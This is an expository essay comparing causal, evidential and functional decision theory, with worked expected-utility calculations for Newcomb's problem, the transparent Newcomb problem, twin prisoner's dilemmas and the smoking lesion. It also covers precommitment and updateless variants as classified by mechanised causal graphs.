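# Logical and functional decision theory: what justifies its counterfactuals, and how much of its success is precommitment

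## Predictors, copies and the standard theories of choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will follow. Two theories have dominated the philosophical debate since the late 1970s. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose causal consequences are best in expectation. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it should choose the act that would be the best news to learn it had taken. The two agree on nearly all everyday choices, but they can disagree when something else matches the agent's choice without being an effect of it. The usual examples are a prediction already made about what the agent will do, and the choice of a copy of the agent who faces the same decision in another room.

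Functional decision theory (FDT) is a newer rival and the best known of a small family called logical decision theories. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed that an agent should choose the output of its decision function rather than a single physical act. An agent's decision function is the mathematical function it carries out to get from beliefs, goals and observations to acts. Both wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of advanced AI. In theory, followers of FDT do very well against predictors and copies. The disagreement is about why they do, and it starts from a framework that all three theories share.

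### Expected utility and the word "if"

An act's expected utility is an average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, in which each outcome counts in proportion to its probability if the agent performs the act. Utility here is just a number for how much the agent wants an outcome; in the problems with money below, dollars stand in for it. Written out, with the sum running over the possible outcomes *o* of an act *a*:

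EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* if *a*) × U(*o*)

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Passing after study has utility 1 and failing after study −8; passing without study has utility 5 and failing without it −2. The expected utility of studying is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study. A tempting argument against studying fails because it holds her result fixed while her act varies, when her result depends on her act. According to that argument, studying is wasted effort if she will pass and also if she will fail, so she should not study.

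Nobody in this debate defends the student's bad argument, but the two sides disagree about what an agent may hold fixed, which depends on how to interpret the "if" in the formula. Yudkowsky and Soares, following the philosopher James Joyce, say the rival theories agree about how to value outcomes but disagree about the standpoint from which to assess acts. To assess an act, an agent constructs a hypothetical, a rough picture of how the world would be if it performed the act, and uses it to calculate the act's expected utility. The theories differ in how they construct this hypothetical.

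An EDT agent builds it by conditioning. It supposes that it has learned that it performs *a*, updates all its beliefs accordingly, and looks at how good things then seem:

EDT: choose the act *a* with the highest E(V | OBS = *x*, ACT = *a*)

V is the utility of the outcome, E is the expectation, *x* is what the agent has observed so far, and the vertical bar means "given that". The formula uses ordinary conditional probability, P(*o* and *a*) divided by P(*a*), so the agent must give every act under consideration a probability above zero.

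A CDT agent intervenes instead of conditioning:

CDT: choose the act *a* with the highest E(V | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*)

The do-operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represents the world as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. To work out do(ACT = *a*), the agent cuts every arrow into its act, sets the act to *a*, and recomputes only what lies downstream.

Suppose an agent can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If we learned that she took the $1, we would guess that she had a reason. Perhaps, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, a strange man nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she took the $1 and everything else in the scene stayed as it is, she would be $99 poorer than if she had taken the $100. Conditioning on the act treats it as evidence about its causes. Intervening on the act cuts that link, so only its effects are considered.

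Causal theorists think an agent who wants good outcomes should care about what its act causes, not what the act is a sign of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. A toss that lands heads is evidence that the next one will too, but it has no effect on the next toss. EDT and CDT give the same answer when the act is correlated with the rest of the world only through its effects.

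### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb thought of a case where it does come up, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor, who has been right 99% of the time in such cases, put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B. She has already made her prediction and left. The agent, who wants only money, may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

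| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An EDT agent asks how likely the million is given each act. The probability is 0.99 given that it takes one box, because the predictor probably foresaw this, and 0.01 given that it takes two.

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

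So the EDT agent takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first sum in their passage on EDT. It is a slip: the same probabilities and payoffs give $990,000 a few pages later.)

A CDT agent represents the problem as a causal graph. The agent's earlier predisposition has arrows to its act and to the prediction, and the prediction has an arrow to the contents of box B. No arrow runs from the act to the prediction. When the agent intervenes on its act, it cuts the arrow from the predisposition to the act, and the chance *p* that box B is full does not change.

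- One box: *p* × $1,000,000
- Two boxes: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than taking one, whatever *p* is. An agent who knows that it reasons this way should expect the predictor to have predicted that it would take both, and so should put *p* at about 0.01. Its expected payoffs are then $10,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, so it still takes both and correctly expects about $11,000.

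The theories disagree even when the predictor is far from perfect. With these payoffs, EDT recommends one-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, barely better than a coin toss, while CDT recommends two-boxing whatever the accuracy.

Evidentialists think the CDT calculation makes the same mistake as the student's excuse for not studying, because it holds fixed something that varies with the choice. Causalists answer that studying helps to produce the pass, whereas leaving $1,000 on the table does not put a million dollars in box B. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* supports the causalist answer by imagining a friend who helped to prepare the boxes, knows what is in B, and can signal which choice would pay better. She would signal "take both" whether B was empty or full. The agent therefore knows in advance what a fully informed adviser would recommend, and it seems perverse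 to do the opposite.

This is a strong argument, but it relies on the same assumption as the sums. The friend advises an agent whose box is already in a known state, and assumes that the agent's choice can vary while that state stays fixed. Someone who thinks the choice and the prediction cannot vary separately will reject this assumption. One-boxers point out that they end up with more money, but philosophers dispute whether this shows anything about who chose rationally. They have not reached a consensus after more than fifty years.

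### The twin prisoner's dilemma

A second problem raises the same difficulty without a mind-reading predictor, whose strangeness might otherwise seem to be the source of the trouble. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each cares only about her own money. They cannot communicate, and both know that they reason in the same way and from the same considerations.

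The CDT agent reasons that she cannot affect what her twin does in the other room. Whatever her twin does, defecting pays her $1,000 more, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and each leaves with $1,000. The EDT agent reasons that her own cooperation would be strong evidence that her twin will cooperate too, so she cooperates.

The agent's payoffs match those of Newcomb's problem in every cell, with "my twin cooperates" in place of "box B is full". The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. The twin case also makes it harder to complain that someone has rigged the game in favour of a certain sort of person, because it involves only two people who think alike, and nobody is rewarding anyone.

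The players also don't have to think exactly alike. In a version from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the agent is 80% confident that her partner will do whatever she does. Confessing brings five years in prison if the partner also confesses and none if the partner stays silent; silence brings eight years if the partner confesses and one if not. Conditioning on each act gives an expected sentence of 4 years for confessing and 2.4 for silence, so an EDT agent stays silent, while a CDT agent confesses. This is closer to situations that people might really face, and closer still for software. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe an artificial agent in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who know its workings well enough to predict it with 90% accuracy.

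### The timeline and precommitment

The static descriptions of both problems leave out dates, and most of the argument about FDT turns on dates. Five stages cover what matters.

| Stage | Newcomb's problem | Twin dilemma with a copied agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chance to commit | The agent can still change what the scan will find | The agent can still change what the copier will duplicate |
| 2. Scan | The predictor gathers her information about the agent | The copier duplicates the agent |
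| 3. Prediction | The predictor makes her forecast and fills box B or leaves it empty | The twin reaches a decision, which plays the part of the forecast |
| 4. Observation | The agent sees two boxes, one of them opaque | The agent learns nothing about the twin's decision |
| 5. Choice | One box or two | Cooperate or defect |

Scan time is when the predictor gathers the information for her prediction, and it matters more than when she makes the prediction. If she scans the agent's brain on Monday and writes down her forecast on Friday, nothing the agent does on Wednesday causally influences the forecast. In the textbook version, the scan happens the night before, without the agent's knowledge, so the agent never has a chance to commit with the problem in mind. The observation stage makes no difference in the two problems so far, but it does in variants where both boxes are transparent and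 the agent sees what the predictor did before choosing.

Precommitment, which philosophers also call binding, is an act that fixes what the agent will do later. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) examines what follows for decision theory if agents can or cannot bind themselves. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes a bound agent as having turned its future self into an automaton that carries out the plan and no longer decides anything. A resolution is much weaker, because a CDT agent that merely resolves to take one box will reconsider when it reaches the boxes, notice that the extra $1,000 is free, and take it. A competent scan would detect this in advance.

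Now give a CDT agent notice of Newcomb's problem before the scan, along with some cheap and reliable way of binding itself. The act to evaluate is no longer the taking of boxes but the binding, and from the binding a chain of arrows runs forward: to the state of the agent that the predictor scans, to her forecast, to the million. This time the intervention does change the probability that box B is full. If the predictor is as accurate about bound agents as about others, the causal sums are:

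- Bind to one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Stay unbound, and so take two boxes later: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The EDT agent reached the same figures at the boxes, but here every step is causal. The CDT agent would bind itself, and would pay up to $979,000 for the means to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares say it "would leap at" the opportunity.

If the same offer comes just after the scan, the CDT agent refuses it, because binding can no longer affect the contents of the box and would only lose the agent $1,000. Soares and Fallenstein show the same reversal in the twin dilemma, with payoffs of 2 for joint cooperation and 1 for joint defection. A program can rewrite itself at time 1, a copier duplicates it at time 2, both copies can rewrite themselves at time 3, and they play at time 4. At time 1 a CDT program rewrites itself to cooperate, because the change will pass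 into the copy and bring it 2 instead of 1. If it missed that chance, it leaves itself unchanged at time 3 and then defects, even though its preferences are the same as before, because it now believes that rewriting itself cannot influence what the other copy does.

Decision theorists disagree less about Newcomb's problem than its reputation suggests. Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that an agent who can commit to one box before the prediction should do so. According to the LessWrong page *Pre-commitment*, two-boxers typically accept this and add only that committing after the prediction is too late. A causal theorist may even hold, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box but not to one-box. The remaining dispute is about what an agent should do if it reaches the boxes without having committed itself, perhaps because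 it had no warning. In that position a CDT agent takes both boxes, while an FDT agent takes one and can expect $990,000.

One explanation of the FDT agent's success is that it reasons correctly about what depends on its choice. On this view, the same computation determines both the act and the prediction, so a hypothetical in which only the act changes is impossible. The competing explanation is that the FDT agent, when it chooses, merely carries out a commitment that any sensible agent would have made before the scan, and that its unusual counterfactuals add nothing.

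The founding paper gives some support to both the explanation from dependence and the explanation from commitment. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe working out the same sum, which fits the first. They also write that FDT agents "simply act as they would have ideally precommitted to act", which fits the second, and Schwarz places FDT in a family of theories reached by generalising the advice to bind oneself in advance. We cannot tell which explanation is right from Newcomb's problem alone, because the million goes to whoever looks like a one-boxer at the scan, however they came to be one.

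## What functional decision theory computes

An FDT agent works out what to do in nearly the same way as a CDT agent. It has a graph of what depends on what, sets one variable in the graph by intervention, follows the arrows to see what else changes, and calculates the expected utility. A CDT agent sets the variable for its physical act, whereas an FDT agent sets the variable for the output of its decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares write the rule like this:

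FDT: choose the act *a* with the highest E(V | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

V, *x* and "do" mean the same as in the CDT formula. *P* is the agent's probability distribution over the variables in its model of the world, and *G* is the graph that connects them. FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) is what the decision function returns given that model and the observations *x*.

### Running the rule

A causal model ordinarily has variables for physical facts, such as what is in a box. An FDT agent's model also needs variables for the values of mathematical functions. One might stand for the value of 6288 + 1048, and a sensible agent would put nearly all its probability on 7336. Arrows run from this variable to the physical things that compute the sum, such as the display of a pocket calculator. Another variable stands for the output of the agent's own decision function on its present inputs, with arrows to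 the agent's act and to anything else that computes the same function or accurately models it.

The agent then goes through the acts open to it, and for each one:

1. It sets the variable for its own output to that act.
2. It recomputes everything downstream, which may include predictions and the choices of copies as well as its own act, and leaves the rest alone.
3. It works out the expected utility of the resulting picture.

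The function returns the act with the highest figure, and the agent's body carries it out.

Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred to avoid the graph, and they first sketch a version that uses a "true" operator instead. The operator would take any logical sentence and give the probabilities that would hold if the sentence were true. An agent could use it to work out how likely one unproved conjecture would be if another were false. Nobody knows how to define this operator, so Yudkowsky and Soares assume, as causal theorists do, that the agent already has a correct graph. They leave open how it could get one.

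### Why the self-reference is harmless

The agent can compute FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) by manipulating a variable that stands for FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) without circularity, because it only needs a name for its output to start. Someone solving an equation similarly writes *x* for the unknown number before she knows its value. Yudkowsky and Soares underline the letters inside the do-operator to show that they belong to the variable's name. The agent can set this variable to "one box" and then to "two boxes" to see what follows, and the value of the function is the output it reaches at the end.

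The model *P* can be finite and refer to itself exactly, even though it contains a variable whose name mentions *P*. A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows that self-reference doesn't require an endless series of descriptions within descriptions. Roughly, for anything a program could do with the description of a program, there is some program that does it with its own description. One example is a "quine", a program that prints its own source code without reading it from a file. A quine usually stores a template with a gap in it and fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template.

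This shows only that an agent can consistently contain a name for its own output. It doesn't establish what else would be different if the output were different, which is a much harder problem.

### The rule on Newcomb's problem

In the FDT agent's graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the output of its function to both its act and the prediction. The prediction determines whether box B is full, and a separate variable makes the prediction accurate with probability 0.99. The probability that box B is full therefore becomes 0.99 when the agent sets its output to "one box" and 0.01 when it sets it to "two boxes". So the agent expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking two.

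The FDT agent gets the same figures as the EDT agent, but it intervenes where the EDT agent conditions. An EDT agent can't assess an act that it is certain it won't perform, because it conditions on its acts. If it starts out certain that it will take both boxes, it can't assess taking only one, so it takes both. An FDT agent with the same certainty can still compare the two acts, because an intervention can set a variable even to a value that has probability zero.

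An FDT agent knows that FDT agents take one box, so it is 99% sure that box B is full. It still doesn't take both boxes, because it never holds that belief fixed when comparing its options. It also believes that box B would almost certainly be empty if its function had returned "two boxes". When it imagines acting differently, it also imagines a different output from the function that produced the act, which doesn't require believing that any signal travels back in time.

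In everyday cases, only the act depends directly on the output. Setting the output is then equivalent to setting the act, so FDT gives the same answer as CDT.

### Answering an observation

FDT also differs from CDT in how the agent uses evidence. A CDT agent that has seen *x* conditions on it, dropping every possibility in which it would have seen something else. This is why "OBS = *x*" appears after the conditioning bar in the CDT formula. In the FDT formula, *x* appears only in the name of the variable to set. An observation therefore determines which of its function's outputs the agent is choosing, but does not change the probabilities in *P*.

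This makes a large difference in Gary Drescher's transparent Newcomb problem, in which the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave behind the $1,000 in box A if it saw both boxes full. The agent sees that both boxes are full.

The words "on seeing both boxes full" prevent a contradiction. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) considers a version in which the predictor forecasts only whether the agent will take one box. An agent could then adopt the rule of taking one box if and only if the million is missing. Every forecast about this agent would be wrong, which contradicts the assumption that the predictor is reliable. A forecast of what the agent would do if it saw both boxes full avoids this, because the agent's rule determines that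 response regardless of what the agent ends up doing.

A CDT agent in front of two full boxes compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both. An EDT agent also takes both, because it already knows what is in box B and its choice can't be evidence about the contents. A predictor who knows this will nearly always leave box B empty for either agent.

The FDT agent's graph contains two outputs of its function, one for seeing box B full and one for seeing it empty. The prediction determines which sight the agent gets, and so which of the two outputs controls its act. If it sees an empty box B, taking both gives it $1,000 instead of nothing, and the predictor takes no interest in what it does in that case. So it would take both there. In front of a full box B, it sets the output for "full" to each act in turn:

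| Output on seeing box B full | Prediction right (99%) | Prediction wrong (1%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | B is full, agent takes B: $1,000,000 | B is empty, agent takes both: $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both boxes | B is empty, agent takes both: $1,000 | B is full, agent takes both: $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

The lower figure is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $990 + $10,010. (Yudkowsky and Soares misprint $10,010 as "$110,00".) So the agent takes only box B and leaves $1,000 in plain sight, which many people find absurd regardless of the calculation.

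The agent is deciding in front of a full box B, but in two of the four cells it sees an empty one. If it excluded those cells, it would compare $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and take both boxes, as other agents do. It takes one box only because it includes them. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for this problem contains a leftover "OBS = full", which would exclude those cells if read as conditioning. They omit it from the calculations that follow, as they must to get the one-box answer.

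MacDermott and colleagues calculate that a CDT or EDT agent expects $990,010 if it can commit beforehand to taking one box when it sees the million. Either agent would make that commitment if offered the chance. The FDT agent expects the same sum without a prior commitment.

### Timeless and updateless decision theory

FDT grew out of two earlier theories that took shape on the discussion site LessWrong in the summer of 2009. Yudkowsky had referred to a "timeless decision theory" (TDT) but had not published it. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) wrote that there seemed little hope of seeing it soon, and built his own theory from ideas then in circulation. Within a week Yudkowsky had posted *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, which includes a one-sentence version of TDT in which the agent should choose as though it controlled the logical output of an abstract computation.

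Yudkowsky gave the full account a year later in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). He starts from ordinary causal networks and makes two changes, both of which FDT keeps. He adds nodes for abstract computations whose results the agent may not know, and he treats the agent's decision as the result of one of these computations.

Dai took the viewpoint of a decision algorithm inside an AI. The algorithm has its own source code, S, and a string X of all its memories and sensory data, and it must return an output Y. Dai treated the world as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. To assess Y, the algorithm works out how the world-program would run if S returned Y everywhere the program calls S on input X. It also has to consider any subroutine that always gives the same output as S, even if its code is different. The algorithm usually can't trace all this with certainty, so Dai gave it a "mathematical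 intuition" that supplies probabilities. He left the workings of this intuition as an open problem.

This procedure doesn't update on X. S can ignore world-programs that never call it on X and don't depend on what it returns for X, since they add the same amount to the value of every option. But it can't ignore a program in which a predictor works out what S would return on X and acts on the answer, even if S never receives X there. This is why the empty boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem stay in the calculation. Dai's theory later became known as "updateless decision theory" (UDT).

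An updateless agent can still learn from evidence, as an example from Dai shows. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones, which are drawn one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, the algorithm states the probability that the next ball is red, and it earns a logarithmic score that rewards accurate probabilities. The best output is always the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is 1/2 at the start and 4/9 if the first ball was red. A Bayesian who updates after every draw gives the same probabilities. The updateless algorithm can match them because its input includes the history of draws, and it can return different outputs for different inputs.

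### From acts to policies

The first version of UDT had the algorithm choose one output for the one input it had received. In February 2010 Dai published a case that this version can't handle. A being makes a copy of you and gives the two copies different numbers, 1 and 2. Each copy chooses option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently, and nothing otherwise.

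Suppose your number is 1 and you consider returning A. This fixes what S does wherever it runs on input "1", but it doesn't obviously fix what S does on input "2", which also affects your payoff. A and B are equally bad if you think the other copy will probably match you, and equally good if you think its choice is independent of yours and equally likely to go either way. An agent that already had the right beliefs about its counterpart would choose well, but the procedure doesn't supply those beliefs.

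Dai's remedy was to choose a whole policy. There are four:

| Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Each gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

Both copies can draw up the same table, because it doesn't depend on which number a copy has. They need a fixed way to break the tie between the two good policies, such as alphabetical order. Each then follows the chosen policy for its own number. Even without a tie, for example if "A, B" paid $12 and "B, A" paid $10, an agent choosing act by act couldn't value A without a view on what its counterpart does.

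McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the revised rule out formally. For every possible mapping *f* from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*)

Here *E* ranges over the possible histories of the world, and M(*f*, *E*) is the probability that the agent's mathematical intuition gives to *E* if the agent implements *f*. The agent finds the mapping with the highest value, looks up its actual input X in it, and returns the output listed there. Choosing the mapping doesn't involve X, so the agent could do it once and use the same mapping for every input.

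Soares and Fallenstein give a more general argument for choosing policies. An agent that chooses policies never does worse than one that updates, because it can copy the updating agent whenever that is best. The updating agent can't always follow the best policy, as the transparent boxes show. The argument assumes that we score both agents by how well they can expect to do before they observe anything, and an opponent could reject that standard.

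The FDT formula above is the older kind, in which the agent sets one output for one input. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that chooses among policies, but that the difference doesn't matter for the problems in their paper. It would matter in Dai's game, where the copy with number 1 would set only its output for "1" and so could not coordinate it with the output for "2".

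### A grid of six theories

According to Soares and Fallenstein, Dai's theory combines two separate ideas, choosing policies and choosing a logical output, and each has a history outside LessWrong. The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1994 for choosing whole policies, and Meacham proposed a procedure similar to Dai's. Another philosopher, Wolfgang Spohn, reached the idea of choosing a logical output independently of Yudkowsky. If the ideas are separate, it should be possible to hold one without the other, and MacDermott and colleagues describe each combination.

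They use mechanised causal graphs. An ordinary causal graph of Newcomb's problem has variables for the decision, the prediction and the utility. A mechanised graph adds a second variable for each of these, its mechanism, which determines how it responds to its influences. The decision's mechanism is the agent's decision rule, which is the same as its policy when the problem has only one decision. An arrow runs from the decision rule to the decision. Another runs from the decision rule to the prediction's mechanism, because a good predictor forecasts differently for different sorts of agent. With transparent boxes, a further arrow runs from the prediction to the decision, since the agent sees what the predictor did.

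On such a graph, an EDT agent conditions on its decision and on its observations, while a CDT agent intervenes on its decision and conditions on its observations. An FDT agent intervenes on its decision rule and conditions on nothing.

An updateless agent therefore has to choose a decision rule instead of a decision, and stop conditioning on what it has seen. Choosing a rule isn't enough, because an agent that takes it as given that box B is full when it looks for the best rule will pick a rule of taking both boxes on seeing a full box.

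The other ingredient is the kind of dependence that the graph represents, which MacDermott and colleagues explain with a twin prisoner's dilemma. An agent and its opponent run identical source code, and a compiler turns each copy of the code into a working policy. What does it mean to intervene on the agent's policy? It could mean changing the physical result of compiling this one copy, in which case the twin carries on as before. Or it could mean changing how that source code compiles wherever anyone compiles it, in which case the twin changes too. They call a graph built on the second reading "logical-causal". Dependence can thus be evidential, causal or logical, and choice can be updateful or updateless, which gives six theories:

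| Theory | Dependence | Choice | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Evidential | Updateful | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Causal | Updateful | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Logical | Updateful | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Evidential | Updateless | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Causal | Updateless | One box | One box | Defect |
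| FDT | Logical | Updateless | One box | One box | Cooperate |

MacDermott and colleagues read FDT as updatelessness plus a different notion of causation, and the row for updateless CDT shows why. This agent uses only physical causation, yet it takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem. It chooses its own decision rule, and the predictor's forecast physically depends on that rule, so a one-boxing rule gets it the million. Updatelessness therefore explains why an FDT agent leaves the $1,000 behind even when it can see the million. Logical dependence only becomes necessary in the twin dilemma, where changing the agent's own compiled policy has no physical effect on the twin's.

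This seems to support the view that FDT's success is really precommitment. An updateless CDT agent considers the same causal chain that an ordinary CDT agent uses when it binds itself before the scan. Even in the twin dilemma, physical causation would be enough if the agent could set the shared source code before anyone copied it, as Soares and Fallenstein's program can at time 1. But when an updateless CDT agent stands at the boxes, the predictor has already scanned it, and it still chooses as if it were now setting the disposition she scanned. The graph doesn't explain why choosing this way is reasonable, so it still needs a justification.

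The six theories are not as neatly separated as they look in the table. MacDermott and colleagues know of no earlier statement of updateful FDT, though they think it resembles Spohn's theory. Timeless decision theory seems to belong in that category too, since its agents choose an act given what they already know. Dai meant his theory to be evidential, but MacDermott and colleagues place it with the logical ones because he seems to have had the same kind of dependence in mind as Yudkowsky and Soares. They also treat FDT as choosing a whole decision rule, so their grid doesn't separate the version of FDT that handles Dai's coordination game from the version that fails it.

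Updateless EDT gives the same answers as FDT in all three problems, and it needs only ordinary conditional probabilities, which one could estimate by watching how similar agents fare. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. They think the two give different answers only in problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined, such as the smoking lesion, in which a hidden condition both makes people want to smoke and gives them cancer.

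## When something depends on a decision procedure

FDT needs a kind of dependence that is broader than the causation CDT uses but narrower than the correlation EDT uses. Yudkowsky and Soares call it subjunctive dependence. Physical systems depend subjunctively on a function when they compute or accurately model it and would have behaved differently had its output been different. If FDT agents succeed because they reason correctly about what depends on their choices, this dependence has to exist.

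In the earlier example, two calculators on opposite sides of the globe both compute 6288 + 1048. Someone who reads 7336 on one can be nearly sure that the other shows the same number, even if their circuits are quite different. She can't be completely sure, because a cosmic ray might have struck one of them or she might have misread the display. A fallible predictor is like a slightly faulty calculator, in that the predictor's errors weaken the link with the agent but don't remove it.

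Philosophers distinguish a type from its tokens. The word "the" is one type, and every printed "the" is a token of it. In these terms, a CDT agent intervenes on a token, while an FDT agent intervenes on the type, which is the output that its function gives for this input wherever anything computes it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the CDT agent's hypothetical to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336, which is possible only if the calculator has a fault.

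Two things can be correlated without either subjunctively depending on the other. Suppose a calculator in Paris and a calculator in Tokyo are both pink by coincidence. If the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the Tokyo calculator would still be pink. But a scribe who copies down whatever the Paris calculator shows would have written something else if it had shown something else, so Yudkowsky and Soares count causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence.

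A common cause is harder to tell apart from it. Any two calculators on Earth share a great deal of history, and one might say that this history explains why they agree. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with two calculators on different sides of the universe, whose makers discovered arithmetic independently. These would agree as well, though no shared event made them agree. (They remain agnostic about what sort of thing a function is.)

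The example is convincing for arithmetic, but Newcomb's problem is quite different. The predictor there has scanned the agent, so the agent's state at the scan is a common cause of the prediction and the act, and a causal theorist can explain why they match without mentioning functions. This explanation is compatible with the one that appeals to functions. The two sides disagree about what the agent should hold fixed when she imagines choosing otherwise, and a useful test is a case with a common cause but no predictor.

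### Lesions and cosmic rays

In the smoking lesion problem, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms published in 1980, smoking is harmless. Some people have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking and also gives them fatal lung cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000, and she can't tell whether she has the lesion.

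The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper noticed that this problem has the same structure as Newcomb's. The lesion takes the place of the agent's predisposition, the cancer takes the place of the prediction, and smoking takes the place of the sure $1,000. If smoking is a reliable sign of the lesion, an EDT agent makes the same calculation as before and refrains. A CDT agent smokes because she can't affect the lesion. Gibbard and Harper concluded that a consistent agent must either take one box and refrain, or take both boxes and smoke.

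An FDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the lesion problem. In her graph for the lesion problem, unlike the one for Newcomb's problem, the only arrow from her function's output goes to her act. No arrow goes to the cancer, because the cancer doesn't result from a computation of her decision. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the lesion changes what she wants, so that she values smoking at $1,000 with it and at −$1 without it. Her wants are an input to her function, so her graph contains two outputs, one for each set of wants, and she doesn't know which of them controls her body. If *p* is the probability that she has the lesion, changing the output for a smoker's wants doesn't change *p*. Smoking therefore has a higher expected value than refraining, by *p* × $1,000.

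Yudkowsky and Soares don't put much weight on this. People usually know what they want, and once an EDT agent has noticed her craving, her decision to smoke is no further evidence of the lesion, so even she can smoke. Philosophers call this the tickle defence. Besides, in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so the correlation that worries them wouldn't exist. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers abandon the problem.

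A lesion that interferes with deciding, and not just with wanting, is a harder case. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) discuss an example from Joyce in which an agent aims a gun at a despot. One person in five has a lesion that strengthens resolve but makes the hand shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they all miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot, and they all hit. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30, and not shooting 0. Two thirds of those who shoot have the lesion, so shooting is evidence that the agent has it and will miss.

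Levinstein and Soares point out that a lesion can't change what a deterministic function returns for given inputs. It can only change whether the agent's body follows that function. In their version, an agent's wiring determines whether they shoot with probability *y*, whatever FDT recommends, and FDT controls the act the rest of the time. When FDT is in control, shooting has an expected value of 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. Recommending it therefore adds 2 × (1 − *y*) overall, so FDT recommends shooting. They admit that agents who shoot may do worse on average than agents who don't, and attribute this to factors outside FDT's control. This defense is awkward because FDT's supporters usually argue for it by citing how well its followers do.

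The cosmic ray problem is cleaner because it involves no doubt about one's own wants. An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny probability that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and if she learns that this has happened, she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose an EDT agent believes that she almost always takes the $1. Taking the $100 would then indicate that a ray had struck her, leaving her $900 down, so she takes the $1, which makes her belief true. A CDT agent evaluates taking the $100 by intervening on her act, and an FDT agent does so by intervening on the output of her decision procedure. Neither intervention changes the probability of a ray, so both agents take the $100.

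Even if only a very odd agent would start with such a belief, it is accurate for any agent who acts on it, and EDT gives her no reason to stop acting on it. So when an agent imagines acting differently, she should sometimes ignore a correlation she has good reason to believe in. CDT already allows for this. The harder task for FDT is to show that CDT ignores too many correlations.

### The argument from binding

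Yudkowsky and Soares take their first argument from Yudkowsky's earlier paper on timeless decision theory. The argument compares two offers of precommitment made to a CDT agent.

1. Before the scan, she would pay to bind herself to taking one box in Newcomb's problem.
2. Before any cancer has spread, she would pay nothing to bind herself to refraining in the lesion problem.
3. If the two problems were alike in everything that matters to choice, she would treat the two offers alike.
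4. So the problems differ in something that matters to choice.

Yudkowsky and Soares say the difference is that the predictor builds an accurate model of the agent and reasons about what she will do, while the lesion does neither.

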